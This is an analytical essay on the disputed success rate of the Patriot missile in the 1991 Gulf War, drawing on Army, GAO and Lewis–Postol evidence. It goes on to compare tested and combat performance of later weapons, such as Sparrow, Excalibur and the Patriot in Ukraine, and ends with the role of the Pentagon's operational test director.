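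The spread from 59 to 61 percent comes from rounding. In 1992 the Army announced success rates of "over 40 percent" in Israel and "over 70 percent" in Saudi Arabia. According to *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman, 1999), it had rounded both down from classified figures. Stein and Kantelis worked for Raytheon, and Zimmerman is a physicist who had testified at the 1992 hearing. A rate of 40 percent over 16 engagements in Israel and 70 percent over 28 in Saudi Arabia averages to 59 percent. The whole numbers that fit best are 7 successes out of 16 and 20 out of 28, which make 27 out of 44, or 61 percent. The total of 27 also matches the 23 warhead kills (52 percent) plus the four mission kills. The exact counts are still classified, but the Army seems to have made one assessment in 1992 rather than three.

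Even by that assessment, the success rate per missile was modest. If 27 engagements succeeded and crews launched 158 Patriots, they had about 17 successes per hundred missiles.

### The Army's evidence

The Patriot project office, which had managed the weapon's development, also judged its performance. Nine officials from that office and related parts of the Army did the scoring with help from Raytheon, which the Army had paid $520,000 for its analysis by April 1992. These people knew the system better than anyone, and the Army could hardly have done without them, but they also had the most to lose from a low score. Nobody outside the programme checked their work until Congress asked for a review.

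There were few records of the Patriot's engagements because the system had no built-in data recorder. Operators could print tracking data by pressing a button, but they did not do so routinely. Near the end of the war, some units put video cameras in front of their screens. The portable recorders that the Israelis attached to their batteries captured only three engagements.

The computer's reports of success were close to worthless as proof. The Patriot's chief engineer told GAO that "the system would still record a kill" even when the fuze went off at six times the required distance. Some crews reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

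One of the two documents the Army relied on for its first study was a spreadsheet that an officer at the air defence school had compiled from telephone calls to units in the Gulf. GAO found entries with no supporting record, and cases in which the caller had reported a diverted Scud but the spreadsheet listed a destroyed warhead. The officer was not surprised. He said he had made the spreadsheet to keep up with events and had never meant it as an analysis of performance.

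The other document was a study of ground damage in Saudi Arabia by the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory. It covered only about a third of the engagements there, and one engineer did the fieldwork in five days in February and 19 in March. He reached the sites days or weeks after the impacts, when people had often filled in the craters and removed the debris, so he relied heavily on photographs and on interviews with Patriot crews. Steven Hildreth of the Congressional Research Service (CRS) found engagements that the Army had scored as causing no damage even though Saudi officers or other witnesses had reported some.

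The report also assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless someone found warhead damage on the ground. But some units had not looked for any. The effect of this assumption is easy to calculate. Let k be the share of warheads that Patriots really destroy, and m the share of the surviving warheads whose damage nobody finds. Then

Scored success rate = k + (1 − k) × m

If the Patriots destroy nothing and searchers miss the damage from 60 percent of the warheads, the scored success rate is 60 percent. If the Patriots destroy one warhead in ten and searchers miss the damage from 55 percent of the rest, the scored rate is again about 60 percent. A scorer who knows only the result cannot tell these cases apart. Lewis and Postol likewise argue in their rejoinder that the Army's method could have produced its published rate without a single real success.

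If this bias was large, the scores should be higher where the searches were worse. The Israelis inspected impact sites quickly and systematically, mostly in and around Tel Aviv, and the Army put the Patriot's success rate in Israel at over 40 percent. In Saudi Arabia, where the searches were patchy, it put the rate at over 70 percent. This difference is consistent with a large bias but doesn't prove it, because the batteries also operated differently in the two countries. Stein and colleagues note that crews in Israel launched manually, which took longer, and tried to protect a larger area than the Patriot's designers had intended.

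During the congressional investigation, the Army redid its study, dropping the spreadsheet and adding other reports of ground damage. The new study produced the figures of April 1992. General Jay Garner, testifying for the Army, said that the Patriot had delivered "a miracle performance" but that the Army had no scientific proof of it. The committee thought the new study had many of the same weaknesses as the old one.

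### What the 9 percent means

For the second study, the Army sorted its evidence into high, medium and low confidence. It had high confidence in about 11 warhead kills, a quarter of the 44 engagements. The deputy project manager told GAO that "high confidence" meant the Army was more confident about these kills than about the others, not that it was certain of them.

GAO then examined those 11 and found that about four, or 9 percent of all engagements, had the strongest evidence. Searchers had recovered a warhead with Patriot fragments or holes in it, or radar data had shown debris from the Scud after a Patriot detonated. The 9 percent includes only the best-documented kills, and there may have been others that nobody documented. Stein and colleagues rightly object that people often quote it as the Patriot's true success rate. GAO wrote "strongest", not "strong", and never calculated a success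 rate or said that the Army's was wrong.

Patriots may also have destroyed fewer than four warheads. An al-Hussein usually broke up whether or not a Patriot had come near it, so debris on the radar was weak evidence of a hit. Holes in recovered warheads were doubtful evidence too. According to congressional investigators quoted by Lewis and Postol, the Army had no scientific analysis to show whether Patriot pellets or the impact with the ground had caused the damage. In each case it relied on one person's opinion, sometimes written down months later. A photograph that supposedly showed a disabled warhead actually showed a fuel tank. Using the Army's own method and evidence, Hildreth concluded that Patriots might have destroyed one warhead.

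Reports from Israel point to a similar number. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, told the House committee that Israeli officers credited the Patriot with hitting one warhead and perhaps partly damaging two more. The batteries had reported hits on the first day of operations in Israel, but the Scuds flew on and exploded on the ground. Investigators found that the reports meant only that the Patriots had detonated at the planned time and place. In 1993 Moshe Arens and General Dan Shomron, the wartime defence minister and chief of staff, said on Israeli television that the Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

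The Israeli government has not published its studies, so outsiders know them only through Pedatzur and these interviews. Stein and colleagues say Israeli data and analysis played a major part in the Army's assessment of Patriot's performance in Israel. If so, two groups had much the same evidence, but one counted about seven successes and the other at most one. They may have disagreed about how much proof a kill required.

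### Damage in Israeli cities

Postol opened the public dispute in the winter of 1991–92 with an article in *International Security*. He used press reports to compare damage in Israel before and after the Patriots arrived, and found that it had increased. The increase was not statistically significant, but he argued that damage should have fallen steeply if Patriots were stopping 96 percent of the Scuds. Stein replied that Postol had misread the data and made arithmetic errors. By his count, casualties and destroyed buildings fell by 33 to 57 percent, which would fit a success rate of over 40 percent.

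Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, made a simpler argument at the 1992 hearing. A Scud carried 500 to 600 pounds of explosive, enough to demolish almost any house. He said more than 30 Scuds fell in the inhabited areas of each country but caused little catastrophic damage, and he concluded that something must have been stopping the warheads.

But a Scud that lands in a field, a street or the sea also destroys no houses, whether or not a Patriot has hit it. To work out how many warheads the Patriots stopped, analysts would need to know how much damage the same missiles would have done without the Patriots. There were only about 16 engagements over Israel, and the damage depended on whether a warhead happened to hit a crowded building, so no comparison could give a reliable answer. In a later study, three physicists, including Lewis, concluded only that the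 available evidence did not support claims that the Patriot had significantly reduced casualties.

Stein and colleagues see this as a retreat from Postol's first position. Lewis and Postol reply that the Army's claim had changed in the meantime. The Army first admitted to failing in 4 percent of engagements and later in about 40 percent, and the first claim was much easier to rule out using the damage figures than the second.

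### Measuring misses on television film

Television crews had filmed many of the engagements, often from the roofs of their hotels in Riyadh, Dhahran and Tel Aviv. In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, Lewis and Postol (1993) used these tapes to judge whether the interceptors had come close enough to damage their targets. They obtained uncut footage where they could, because broadcasters usually cut an engagement down to its most dramatic moments.

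The tapes have obvious limits. The cameras moved, nobody had recorded where most of them stood or what lenses they used, and a flat picture does not show depth. The cameras also recorded only 30 frames a second. At an altitude of 10 to 12 kilometres, where many of the intercept attempts took place, a Scud travelled at 2.0 to 2.2 kilometres per second, so it moved about 70 metres between frames. By 3 kilometres the air had slowed the warhead to about half that speed, and it moved about 33 metres between frames. With gaps this large, the tapes cannot show whether a Patriot came within the 5 to 10 metres it needed to destroy a warhead.

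Video can show very large misses, however. A Patriot is invisible at night after its motor burns out, but its exploding warhead makes a bright fireball that stays in one place for 10 to 15 frames. Lewis and Postol used the fireball as a fixed point to correct for the camera's movement. In the first frame that showed the fireball, they measured the distance on the screen from its centre to the Scud, then divided this by the distance the Scud moved on the screen between frames to get a ratio, N. Since a Patriot met its target nearly head-on, it would usually explode on or near the Scud's path. The camera angle then shortens both distances on the screen by the same proportion, so N is the same from any angle.

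One correction remains. The Patriot may have exploded at any time since the previous frame, and the Scud kept moving until the camera took the next picture. If J is the real distance the Scud travels per frame, then

Distance at the moment of explosion = J × (N − x), with x between 0 and 1

This applies when the fireball appears behind the Scud, as it did in nearly all the misses. The value of x is unknown but cannot exceed 1, so the real distance is at least J × (N − 1). Lewis and Postol called an attempt a "clear miss" only if N was 3 or more, which means the Patriot exploded at least 2J from the warhead. That distance is 140 metres at high altitude and 66 metres at low altitude.

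Most misses were much larger. On the night of 26 January 1991, a battery in Riyadh launched two Patriots at one Scud. The first exploded about nine frame-lengths behind the Scud. The correction gives a distance of at least 560 metres, and Lewis and Postol put the likely figure at about 630. The Patriot may have destroyed itself after failing to find its target. The clear misses averaged about ten frame-lengths. Postol (1992) described press video to Congress as "a very crude tool by scientific standards", but most of the misses were large enough to show up even on press video.

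When the fireball covered the Scud, Lewis and Postol could not tell from the film whether the Patriot had hit it, so they looked at what happened next. If a bright object came out of the fireball on the Scud's path, fell to the ground and produced a flash there, they concluded that the warhead had survived.

Lewis and Postol added more tapes after 1993. Sullivan and colleagues, the panel of physicists who reviewed the dispute, counted up to 32 intercept attempts against 15 to 17 Scuds on the tapes. Lewis and Postol scored 24 of the attempts as clear misses and eight as overlaps. In four engagements the Patriot seemed to have hit some part of the Scud. They judged 12 more engagements from damage, flashes on the ground or other evidence. They found no warhead kills in the 29 engagements, two of which may be duplicates. They scored 28 as failures and one as only a possible failure, because that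 Scud may have fallen outside the defended area.

### The conflict with the Army's figures

The Army's 59 percent success rate implies about 18 failures in 44 engagements. Lewis and Postol counted at least 26, so the two counts conflict even if every unfilmed engagement was a success. Sullivan and colleagues applied a stricter test, keeping only the engagements with extensive ground damage or a flash on the ground. That left 19 failures, one more than the Army's total for the whole war. Even to come that close to the Army's figure, the other 25 engagements would all have to be successes. If each had a 59 percent chance of success, the probability of that would be about two in a million.

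Stein and colleagues sorted the same 29 engagements by the best reason for calling each a failure. Their list shows how much those judgments depend on the flashes.

| Best evidence of failure | Engagements |
|---|---|
| Extensive damage on the ground | 8 |
| Every visible Patriot clearly missed | 4 |
| An object left the fireball on an unchanged path | 3 |
| A flash on the ground | 12 |
| Other reasons | 2 |

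Without the 12 engagements that rest on flashes, Lewis and Postol are left with at most 17 failures, which is consistent with the Army's figures. Their measurements of miss distance drew most of the criticism, but only four engagements depend on those measurements alone. Their findings therefore contradict the Army's figures only if the flashes came from exploding warheads.

### Objections to the clear misses

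At the 1992 hearing, Zimmerman argued that television would always make a good intercept look like a miss. A Patriot has to explode just in front of the warhead, but by the camera's next frame the Scud has moved on, so the explosion appears behind it. He was right about the effect, but it is at most one frame-length, which x in the formula allows for.

Stein and colleagues later constructed an example that the formula seems to get wrong. A Scud 5 kilometres up falls at 1 kilometre per second almost straight towards the camera, at an angle of 7 degrees to the line of sight. A Patriot approaches at 30 degrees to the Scud's path, passes within 10 metres of it and damages the warhead. From this angle, the Scud moves only about 4 metres per frame across the line of sight. The fireball appears 3.8 frame-lengths away, which is only about 15 metres across the line of sight, but Lewis and Postol would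 call it a clear miss.

The case works only if the fireball is small. Stein and colleagues assumed a width of 25 metres, based on a daylight photograph of a test, so the edge is 12.5 metres from the centre and the Scud, at 15 metres, appears just outside it. On the night-time tapes from the Gulf, the fireballs looked 100 metres wide or more, probably because of glare in the cameras or the air. A fireball that size would have covered the Scud, and Lewis and Postol would have counted the attempt as a possible hit. They had estimated the size from engagements in which they knew the locations of both the camera and the Scud's impact, and Zimmerman had accepted in 1993 that the fireballs on the tapes were large. Lewis and Postol add in their rejoinder that at an altitude of 5 kilometres no camera had a view closer to head-on than 13 degrees. The three-frame rule could therefore fail with some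 other set of tapes, but probably not with these.

Stein and colleagues also say there is physical proof of success in two engagements that look like clear misses. In one, searchers recovered Scud debris with holes from Patriot pellets, and in the other they found parts of a Patriot embedded in the debris. Lewis and Postol reply that neither description says the debris came from a warhead. After a Scud broke up, its tanks and motor fell behind the warhead. The Patriots on the tapes exploded there, so one would expect to find holes in those pieces.

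Another objection is that if crews fired three Patriots at each Scud, two of the three would miss even in a perfect defence, so many misses on film would be weak evidence that the defence failed. This is a good reason not to quote the 24 clear misses as a failure rate. It does not affect the scores for whole engagements, where an engagement counts as a failure only when no Patriot stopped the Scud.

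### Was the falling light the warhead?

Zimmerman also suggested that the bright object on the tapes might be a piece of the missile's body. Lewis and Postol identified the object by how fast it fell. It usually reached the ground 9 to 15 seconds after an intercept attempt. Sullivan and colleagues calculated that a warhead would fall from 11 kilometres in about 10 seconds, while an empty fuel tank or a section of the body, which meets much more air resistance for its weight, would take 25 to 50 seconds.

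Stein and colleagues answered that these times would fit many situations, from an intact Scud seen above 21 kilometres to a detached warhead seen below 3 kilometres. But in every situation they list, the object is either a warhead or a missile with its warhead attached. Their calculation shows that the altitude is uncertain, but it does little to suggest that the object was something else.

The clear misses would still be misses if the visible object was not the warhead. The warhead fell faster than the other pieces, so it would have been further ahead. In all but two of these cases, the Patriot exploded behind the visible object, so it would have missed the warhead by even more.

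Some doubt remains about why the object glowed. Lewis and Postol thought friction with the air could explain it. Sullivan and colleagues disagreed and thought something was probably burning. One of the panel's six members, O'Dean Judd of Los Alamos National Laboratory, had reservations about the identification of the warhead, though he supported the panel's general conclusions about the value of the tapes.

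### What caused the flashes

The tapes usually show a flash when the bright object reaches the ground. Scud warheads contained Tritonal, a mixture of TNT and powdered aluminium. Some of the aluminium burns only after the explosion, when it mixes with the air, and this could light up the scene for between a tenth of a second and a second. Sullivan and colleagues judged that the flashes were consistent with such an explosion.

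Stein and colleagues complain that the panel asked whether a warhead could have caused the flashes but hardly considered what else could have. Leftover fuel might have exploded, or the impact itself might have produced the flashes. In American tests, an anti-tank missile with no explosive made similar flashes when it hit its target. The panel's own figures lend the impact explanation some support. An intact al-Hussein would hit the ground with about 2,700 megajoules of kinetic energy, more than twice the 1,100 megajoules in its explosive.

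But most al-Husseins broke up. A detached warhead arrives without the fuel tanks and with only about 74 megajoules of kinetic energy, a fifteenth of the energy of the explosive. Stein and colleagues say that some Scuds stayed in one piece. Lewis and Postol cite the Patriot's project manager as saying that only one did, and that its warhead exploded.

The tapes also provide a rough check on whether exploding warheads caused the flashes. They show 18 engaged Scuds reaching the ground, and 17 of them produced a flash. The one that did not was a known dud. At least five of the flashes came from warheads that certainly exploded, because they caused heavy damage or casualties, including the one that hit the barracks at Dhahran. The pattern fits that explanation, though a single dud is a small sample.

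Stein and colleagues answer that more warheads failed to explode than were recovered as duds. They say that the Army used the word "dud" only for warheads intact enough to be confirmed as duds, and that some small craters showed that other warheads had also failed to explode properly. Lewis and Postol reply that the Army defined a dud as any warhead too damaged to explode on impact, and that it reported only three duds among the engaged Scuds, plus two warheads that exploded weakly.

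The small number of recovered duds is a problem for the Army's supporters. If Patriots destroyed 23 warheads and searchers recovered three as duds, the other 20 or so must have exploded in the air, burned, or landed as duds that nobody recovered. That is possible, especially in the Saudi desert, but 20 is a lot of warheads to be unaccounted for. Stein and his co-authors also seem to have known how the Army had scored particular engagements. They could have settled the argument by naming one flash that came from a confirmed dud, but they didn't. This doesn't prove that they had no example, since much of the data was classified, but they did use other classified details when those helped their case.

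### Could any engagement have passed?

Stein and colleagues argue that Lewis and Postol's criteria made it almost impossible for an intercept to count as a success. An engagement passed only if the Scud caused no heavy damage, the Patriot did not clearly miss, and the Scud came out of the fireball looking different and on a different path, then made no flash on the ground. But a few pellets might disable a warhead without changing its path. If a Patriot made the warhead explode in the air, the two explosions might look like one on video.

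The criticism is right about some individual scores. One Scud overlapped with a fireball, changed in appearance, made no flash and turned out to be a dud. Lewis and Postol still scored it as a failure, partly because they thought pellets were unlikely to reach the fuze, which was behind the explosive, without setting the explosive off. Stein and colleagues reply that the warhead had vulnerable electronics at both ends and that pellets could arrive from a wide range of angles. "Unknown" would have been a fairer score for this engagement and for the three in which an object merely left the fireball on an unchanged path.

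The criticism is wrong about the method as a whole. A Patriot that destroyed or disabled a warhead would have prevented the explosion on the ground. If Patriots had done this in half of the engagements, about nine of the 18 Scuds that the cameras followed down should have landed without exploding, but only one did.

Stein and colleagues' more general point, that other accounts may also fit the tapes, is harder to dismiss. The panel showed that Lewis and Postol's account was consistent with the tapes, but it did not analyse them itself or vouch for the measurements. It concluded that another analyst might score a few engagements differently but would be very unlikely to overturn the finding that the Patriot had performed very poorly.

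### Why the dispute did not close

The sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch open their book *The Golem at Large* (1998) with the Patriot. They argue that the parties could not settle the dispute because they did not share a definition of success. Success could mean destroying warheads, saving lives, raising morale or helping to keep Israel out of the war. Each definition needed its own measurements, which people could also dispute.

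"Intercept" was loosely defined in 1991, and the official rate fell partly because the Army began to specify what it was counting. But the loose definition does not explain the widest disagreement, because both sides were counting destroyed warheads. The Army claimed that Patriots had destroyed 52 percent of them, and Lewis and Postol found that Patriots had destroyed none.

That disagreement lasted partly because nobody compared the two sets of evidence. The Army's study of the television tapes, which it commissioned from its test range at White Sands, concluded that the tapes could not show how well the Patriot had performed. It relied mostly on edited news broadcasts. Lewis and Postol could not see the Army's score for any particular Scud. A list of 44 dates and scores would have shown which engagements were in dispute. In March 1994 the American Physical Society, which had appointed the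 panel, offered to carry out a joint study if it could use the classified data. The Department of Defense declined two months later, saying that another review would add little.

People on every side had something at stake. Raytheon sold the Patriot and helped score its performance, and at the 1992 hearing Zimmerman and Zraket presented charts and tapes that the company had prepared. Lewis and Postol had tied their reputations to the claim that the Patriot failed, though they worked from public tapes that anyone could check and had asked the Physical Society to review their analysis. The panel concluded that a weapon's programme office and manufacturer should never be the only ones to study its performance in war. It also recommended sending technical staff with new weapons to collect data, since crews in combat have no time to do so. Stein and colleagues agreed with both recommendations.

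### How high the success rate could have been

The agreed failures are enough to calculate the Patriot's maximum possible success rate, even without the classified scores. The table uses an assumed total of 44 engagements and counts each one as a success unless it is listed as a failure.

| Failures accepted | Highest possible success rate per engagement |
|---|---|
| The 8 with extensive ground damage, which both sides accept | 82% |
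| The Army's own count, about 17 | 61% |
| Lewis and Postol's count, 26 to 28 | 36 to 41% |

The first row alone rules out the 96 percent that the Army reported in March 1991. The last row is a generous upper bound, because it counts every engagement without usable film as a success. If the filmed engagements were a random sample, no successes in 26 would put the success rate below about 11 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The crews filmed from three cities, so the sample was not random, but nobody has given a reason why the Patriot should have done far better elsewhere.

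The evidence therefore favours a very low success rate, probably no more than a few warheads in the whole war, but does not establish that the number was zero. A Patriot may have disabled the dud warhead that Lewis and Postol scored as a Patriot failure, and there is too little public information to judge the two deflections the Army claimed. The Army has never released its scores for individual Scuds.

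## Whether later precision weapons show the same gap

The Sparrow and the Patriot are well known partly because they disappointed, so they may be poor guides to how weapons usually perform. Suppose 100 weapons are used in combat and 10 do far worse than they did in tests. If historians write about nine of those 10 but only nine of the 90 that worked, half of the weapons they describe will be failures, although only one in ten of all the weapons failed.

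An analyst would need a base rate to answer this objection. They would list every weapon that has both a test prediction and a combat record, divide each weapon's success rate in combat by its predicted rate, and calculate the share of weapons whose ratio falls below some threshold, such as one half. For the Sparrow over Vietnam, the ratio is 16/71, or 0.23, using hits per firing attempt.

Nobody appears to have published a list comparing the predicted and combat performance of later precision weapons, and it would be hard to compile. Armed forces seldom release their predictions, and the Patriot dispute shows how uncertain combat records can be. Most later cases have a combat rate but no published prediction to compare it with.

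The objection is weaker for Vietnam than it looks, because the low kill rate there doesn't depend on picking the worst missile. American fighters fired three kinds of guided missile, the Sparrow, the Sidewinder and the Falcon, and none of them scored kills in more than about 18 percent of firing attempts over the whole war. But these were early missiles, and later ones may have come closer to their test results.

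### Sparrows and Sidewinders in 1991

CSBA puts the success rate per missile for US Air Force fighters in the 1991 Gulf War at 51 percent for the Sparrow and 67 percent for the Sidewinder, several times the Vietnam rates. Other ways of counting give very different figures for the same war.

| What the count covers | Successes | Rate per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force Sparrows, hits (CSBA) | 34 of 67 | 51% |
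| Air Force Sparrows, kills (Watts) | 24 of 67 | 36% |
| Sparrows fired beyond visual range, hits (CSBA) | 22 of 28 | 79% |
| Navy and Marine Sparrows, kills (Higby) | 1 of 21 | 5% |
| Air Force Sidewinders (CSBA) | 12 of 18 | 67% |
| Air Force Sidewinders, including launches by mistake | 12 of about 48 | 25% |

The 51 percent figure is a hit rate, and some of the hits were on wreckage. The 79 percent figure and the 61.9 percent that Watts prefers both leave out the fights in which every missile missed. For the Sidewinder, CSBA excluded about 30 missiles that F-16 pilots launched by accident while switching quickly between weapon modes. Excluding them is fair when judging the missile's performance, because they had no target, but the accidental launches still used them up.

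The Navy and Marine figure comes from *Promise and Reality* (Higby, 2005), a paper for the US Air War College. It is surprisingly low, given that the Air Force used the same missile against the same enemy. Some of the 21 may never have left an aircraft, since the total is based on logistics records. But the Air Force's F-15C pilots also had real advantages. They trained only for air combat, and their radars could identify an aircraft from the echo of its spinning engine blades.

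Radar aircraft took over much of the work that crews over Vietnam had done for themselves. In 27 of 33 engagements with Iraqi aeroplanes, controllers aboard an E-3, a large jet with a rotating radar dish, found and identified the enemy before the fighters' own radars detected it, at an average distance of more than 70 nautical miles. Once an E-3 controller had declared an aircraft hostile, crews could attack it without first flying close enough to identify it by sight.

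The opponents were also easier. According to Higby, Iraqi pilots took no evasive action after a fighter's radar locked on to them, because of poor training, faulty warning equipment or both. In January 1999, American fighters fired six radar-guided missiles of three types at two Iraqi MiG-25s, and all missed. If each missile had the F-15Cs' 1991 kill probability of 36 percent, all six would miss about 7 percent of the time, so the misses are only weak evidence that the 1991 rate depended on passive targets.

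The missile had also improved. Watts cites an estimate that about 66 percent of the Sparrows fired in 1971–73 malfunctioned. That failure rate would limit hits to at most about 34 percent of shots, even against targets flying straight, and the F-15Cs' hit rate was well above that. Besides replacing the vacuum tubes, engineers had given the missile a better seeker for low-flying targets.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the missile itself. In the fights of January 1967, when crews over Vietnam had height, clear air and time, 23 percent of the old Sparrows they fired scored kills. If that was the missile's true rate in good conditions, then conditions account for more than half of the rise from 8 percent to 36. But the figure comes from only 22 missiles, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 8 to 45 percent. Israeli crews also did well with the old model in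 1973, scoring five kills with 12 Sparrows.

The 1991 record therefore shows that a guided missile can work well in combat, but without the forecast for the 1991 model, we can't tell whether testers had predicted its success. Its 51 percent hit rate was still below the 71 percent that testers had predicted for an earlier version before Vietnam.

### GAO's review of the 1991 air campaign

Guided bombs might have a smaller test-combat gap than air-to-air missiles, because targets such as bridges cannot take evasive action. Watts reports that laser-guided bombs, which steer towards a spot of laser light on the target, hit nearly half the time from their first combat trials in 1968. However, they needed clear air, which crews did not always have in 1991.

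After the war, manufacturers and the Department of Defense made strong claims for these bombs, the F-117 stealth aircraft and the Tomahawk cruise missile. In GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air Campaign* (1997), congressional auditors compared those claims with the available data. They found that some sensors for finding targets and guiding weapons were less capable than the department had reported, or did not work at all, at higher altitudes or in cloud, smoke, dust or humidity. They called many post-war claims "overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the best available data, or unverifiable", in a passage reprinted by Air & Space Forces Magazine.

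The review angered supporters of air power. One critic quoted in the magazine called it "the analytical equivalent of a dumb bomb" and complained that GAO had not allowed for inherent differences in what it was comparing. The worry is reasonable, because if commanders sent the guided weapons against the hardest targets, a simple comparison of results would make those weapons look worse than they were.

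That objection applies to GAO's comparison of expensive weapons with cheap ones. It is a much weaker defense of the claims about sensors, because a sensor that cannot see through cloud has that limitation whatever the target is.

Still, GAO measured exaggeration after the war, which differs from the gap between test and combat performance because a company can exaggerate the record of a bomb that did exactly as well as its tests predicted. The review is more useful as a warning about the data. FlightGlobal reported that GAO thought damage assessments were too poor to establish how effective the guided weapons had been, so it would be hard to compare predicted and actual rates even for the best-known precision weapons of 1991. GAO also cautioned that many advanced systems had needed particular conditions to work well, and that commanders could not count on those conditions in the next war.

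### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot did much better when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot crews had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. If all nine were successes, we can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate per engagement was at least 72 percent.

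The Army had improved the Patriot since 1991, and some batteries had a new interceptor, the PAC-3, which destroys its target by colliding with it. But the targets were also easier, because Iraq fired short-range missiles that flew more slowly than the al-Hussein and did not break up in the same way. The 2003 record is good evidence that the Patriot worked against those missiles, but only weak evidence of how it would have done against the missiles of 1991.

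Patriot crews also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. There were many friendly aircraft in the sky and very few enemy missiles, so even a low rate of misidentification could be deadly. According to the Board, the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had performed poorly in training exercises before the war, but the Army had not fixed the problem. A kill rate against enemy missiles excludes such errors.

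### When the enemy adapts

A weapon can fall short of its test results from the first day of a war because the tests were unrepresentative. Enemy adaptation is a separate cause, and it can lower the success rate of a weapon that at first performs as its testers predicted. It also makes combat data go out of date.

The clearest recent example is Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. GPS signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur had hit its targets in Ukraine about 70 percent of the time at first, but only 6 percent after six weeks of Russian countermeasures. By those figures, the average number of shells needed for each hit rose from 1.4 to about 17. Two months later the *Washington Post*, citing confidential Ukrainian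 assessments, also reported a fall to below 10 percent, though over months.

An average over the whole period would be misleading. If crews had fired half their shells before the jamming and half after it, their overall hit rate would have been 38 percent, which is far too low for the first weeks and far too high for the later ones. A planner would have done better to use the latest month's figure, even though it came from fewer shells.

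Enemy adaptation and poor testing can both contribute to the same gap. Engineers knew long before 2022 that an enemy could jam GPS, and they could fire shells past a jammer on a test range. But they could not know exactly which signals Russian units would transmit or how quickly those units would improve.

The Patriot's record in Ukraine is harder to interpret. In May 2023 a Ukrainian crew shot down a Kinzhal, an air-launched missile that Russia had presented as very difficult to intercept. Defence Blog's *Ukraine says Patriot intercepted over 140 ballistic missiles* calls this the first confirmed interception of a Kinzhal in combat. The Kinzhal and the ground-launched Iskander-M, from which Russia developed it, can swerve near the end of their flight, as Missile Matters' *What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?* explains, and an interceptor uses up energy following each turn.

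The Iskander-M has been able to manoeuvre since it entered service in 2006, but in 2025 Ukrainian officials began to describe improvements in how Russian missiles used this ability. Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's Air Force, said that the manoeuvres made it harder for the Patriot's software to calculate where to meet the target. The first two rows below show results for two nights that summer from Euromaidan Press' *TWZ*, an article about a report on these changes.

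| Period | Ballistic missiles stopped | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June 2025 | 1 of 7 | Report covered by Euromaidan Press |
| 9 July 2025 | 7 of 13 | Report covered by Euromaidan Press |
| December 2025 | about 25% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| January 2026 | 40% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| February 2026 | 30% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| June 2026 | 40% | Ukraine's Defence Ministry |

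The winter figures come from a monthly monitor by the data analyst Marcus Welsch and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation. The June 2026 figure comes from Euromaidan Press' *Year ago, Russia fired 28 ballistic missiles in month at Ukraine* (2026). All these counts probably depend on Ukraine's own reports, and Ukraine has reasons both to reassure its public and to show its allies that it needs more interceptors.

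Single nights vary a great deal. On 12–13 January 2026 Ukraine reported downing just two of 18 ballistic missiles, according to Kyiv Independent's *Chart of the week* (2026). The monthly figures show no steady decline, and none of them is the Patriot's kill probability. They cover every ballistic missile fired at the country, including those aimed at places with no Patriot nearby:

National interception rate = share of missiles engaged × success rate per engagement

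A national interception rate of 40 percent could mean that crews engaged half of the missiles and stopped 80 percent of those, or that they engaged 80 percent and stopped half. *Iskander*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, found that Ukraine intercepted no Iskander or Kinzhal missile in 273 of the 345 attacks that included them. It likewise warned that this did not imply a failure of the Patriot, because Ukraine had only six batteries.

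A shortage of interceptors can lower both the share of incoming missiles engaged and the success rate per engagement. According to Michigan Public's *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (2026), RTX (formerly Raytheon) and Lockheed Martin had been making fewer than 1,000 Patriot interceptors a year, at about $4 million each, while Russia and Iran were firing ballistic missiles faster than that. A crew running short may not fire at some missiles, or may fire one interceptor at each instead of two. Firing only one lowers the success rate per engagement even though neither side's missiles have changed.

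The Russian changes probably made interception harder, but the published interception rates cannot show by how much. The evidence for adaptation comes more from officials' descriptions of the new flight paths than from those rates.

Defenders had much better conditions in a smaller engagement on 23 June 2025, when Iran gave notice before firing 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. President Trump said the defenders, who included Patriot crews, had shot down 13 and let one go because it was no threat. After satellite images showed damage to a dome housing communications equipment, the Pentagon confirmed that one missile had hit the base. Shooting down 13 of 14 is still a high rate, but defenders who expect an attack and have enough interceptors should do better than crews in Kyiv.

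This evidence suggests that a gap as large as the Sparrow's is not inevitable. The weapons did better against opponents who could do little to respond or had not yet learned how. A base rate across all weapons would hide that difference, so a planner should look first for past cases where the enemy had a similar chance to react.

### The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation

In 1983 Congress tried to make test results more trustworthy by creating the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Defense Department official who oversees the tests and does not answer to the services that buy the weapons. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by POGO, a group that campaigns against waste and abuse in government, traces the decision to failures such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in combat in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

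Title 10 of the U.S. Code sets out the director's powers. The services cannot begin operational testing of a major weapon until the director has approved the test plan in writing, and the director decides how many weapons they must buy for the tests. Afterwards the director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The department cannot move to full production until Congress has the report.

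Several rules for operational tests address problems that had undermined earlier tests. The manufacturer's employees cannot take part, except in jobs they would also do in combat, and a computer simulation alone does not count as an operational test. These rules would have prevented some of the special treatment that test missiles received before Vietnam.

But the law only requires the director to report on the tests. The Secretary can order full production of a weapon that the director has judged ineffective, as long as Congress has received the report. The department can also send a weapon to war before the tests are finished, as the Army did with the PAC-2 Patriot in 1990, and the director then reports as soon as practicable. This part of the law also doesn't require anyone to compare a weapon's wartime results with the test predictions after a war.

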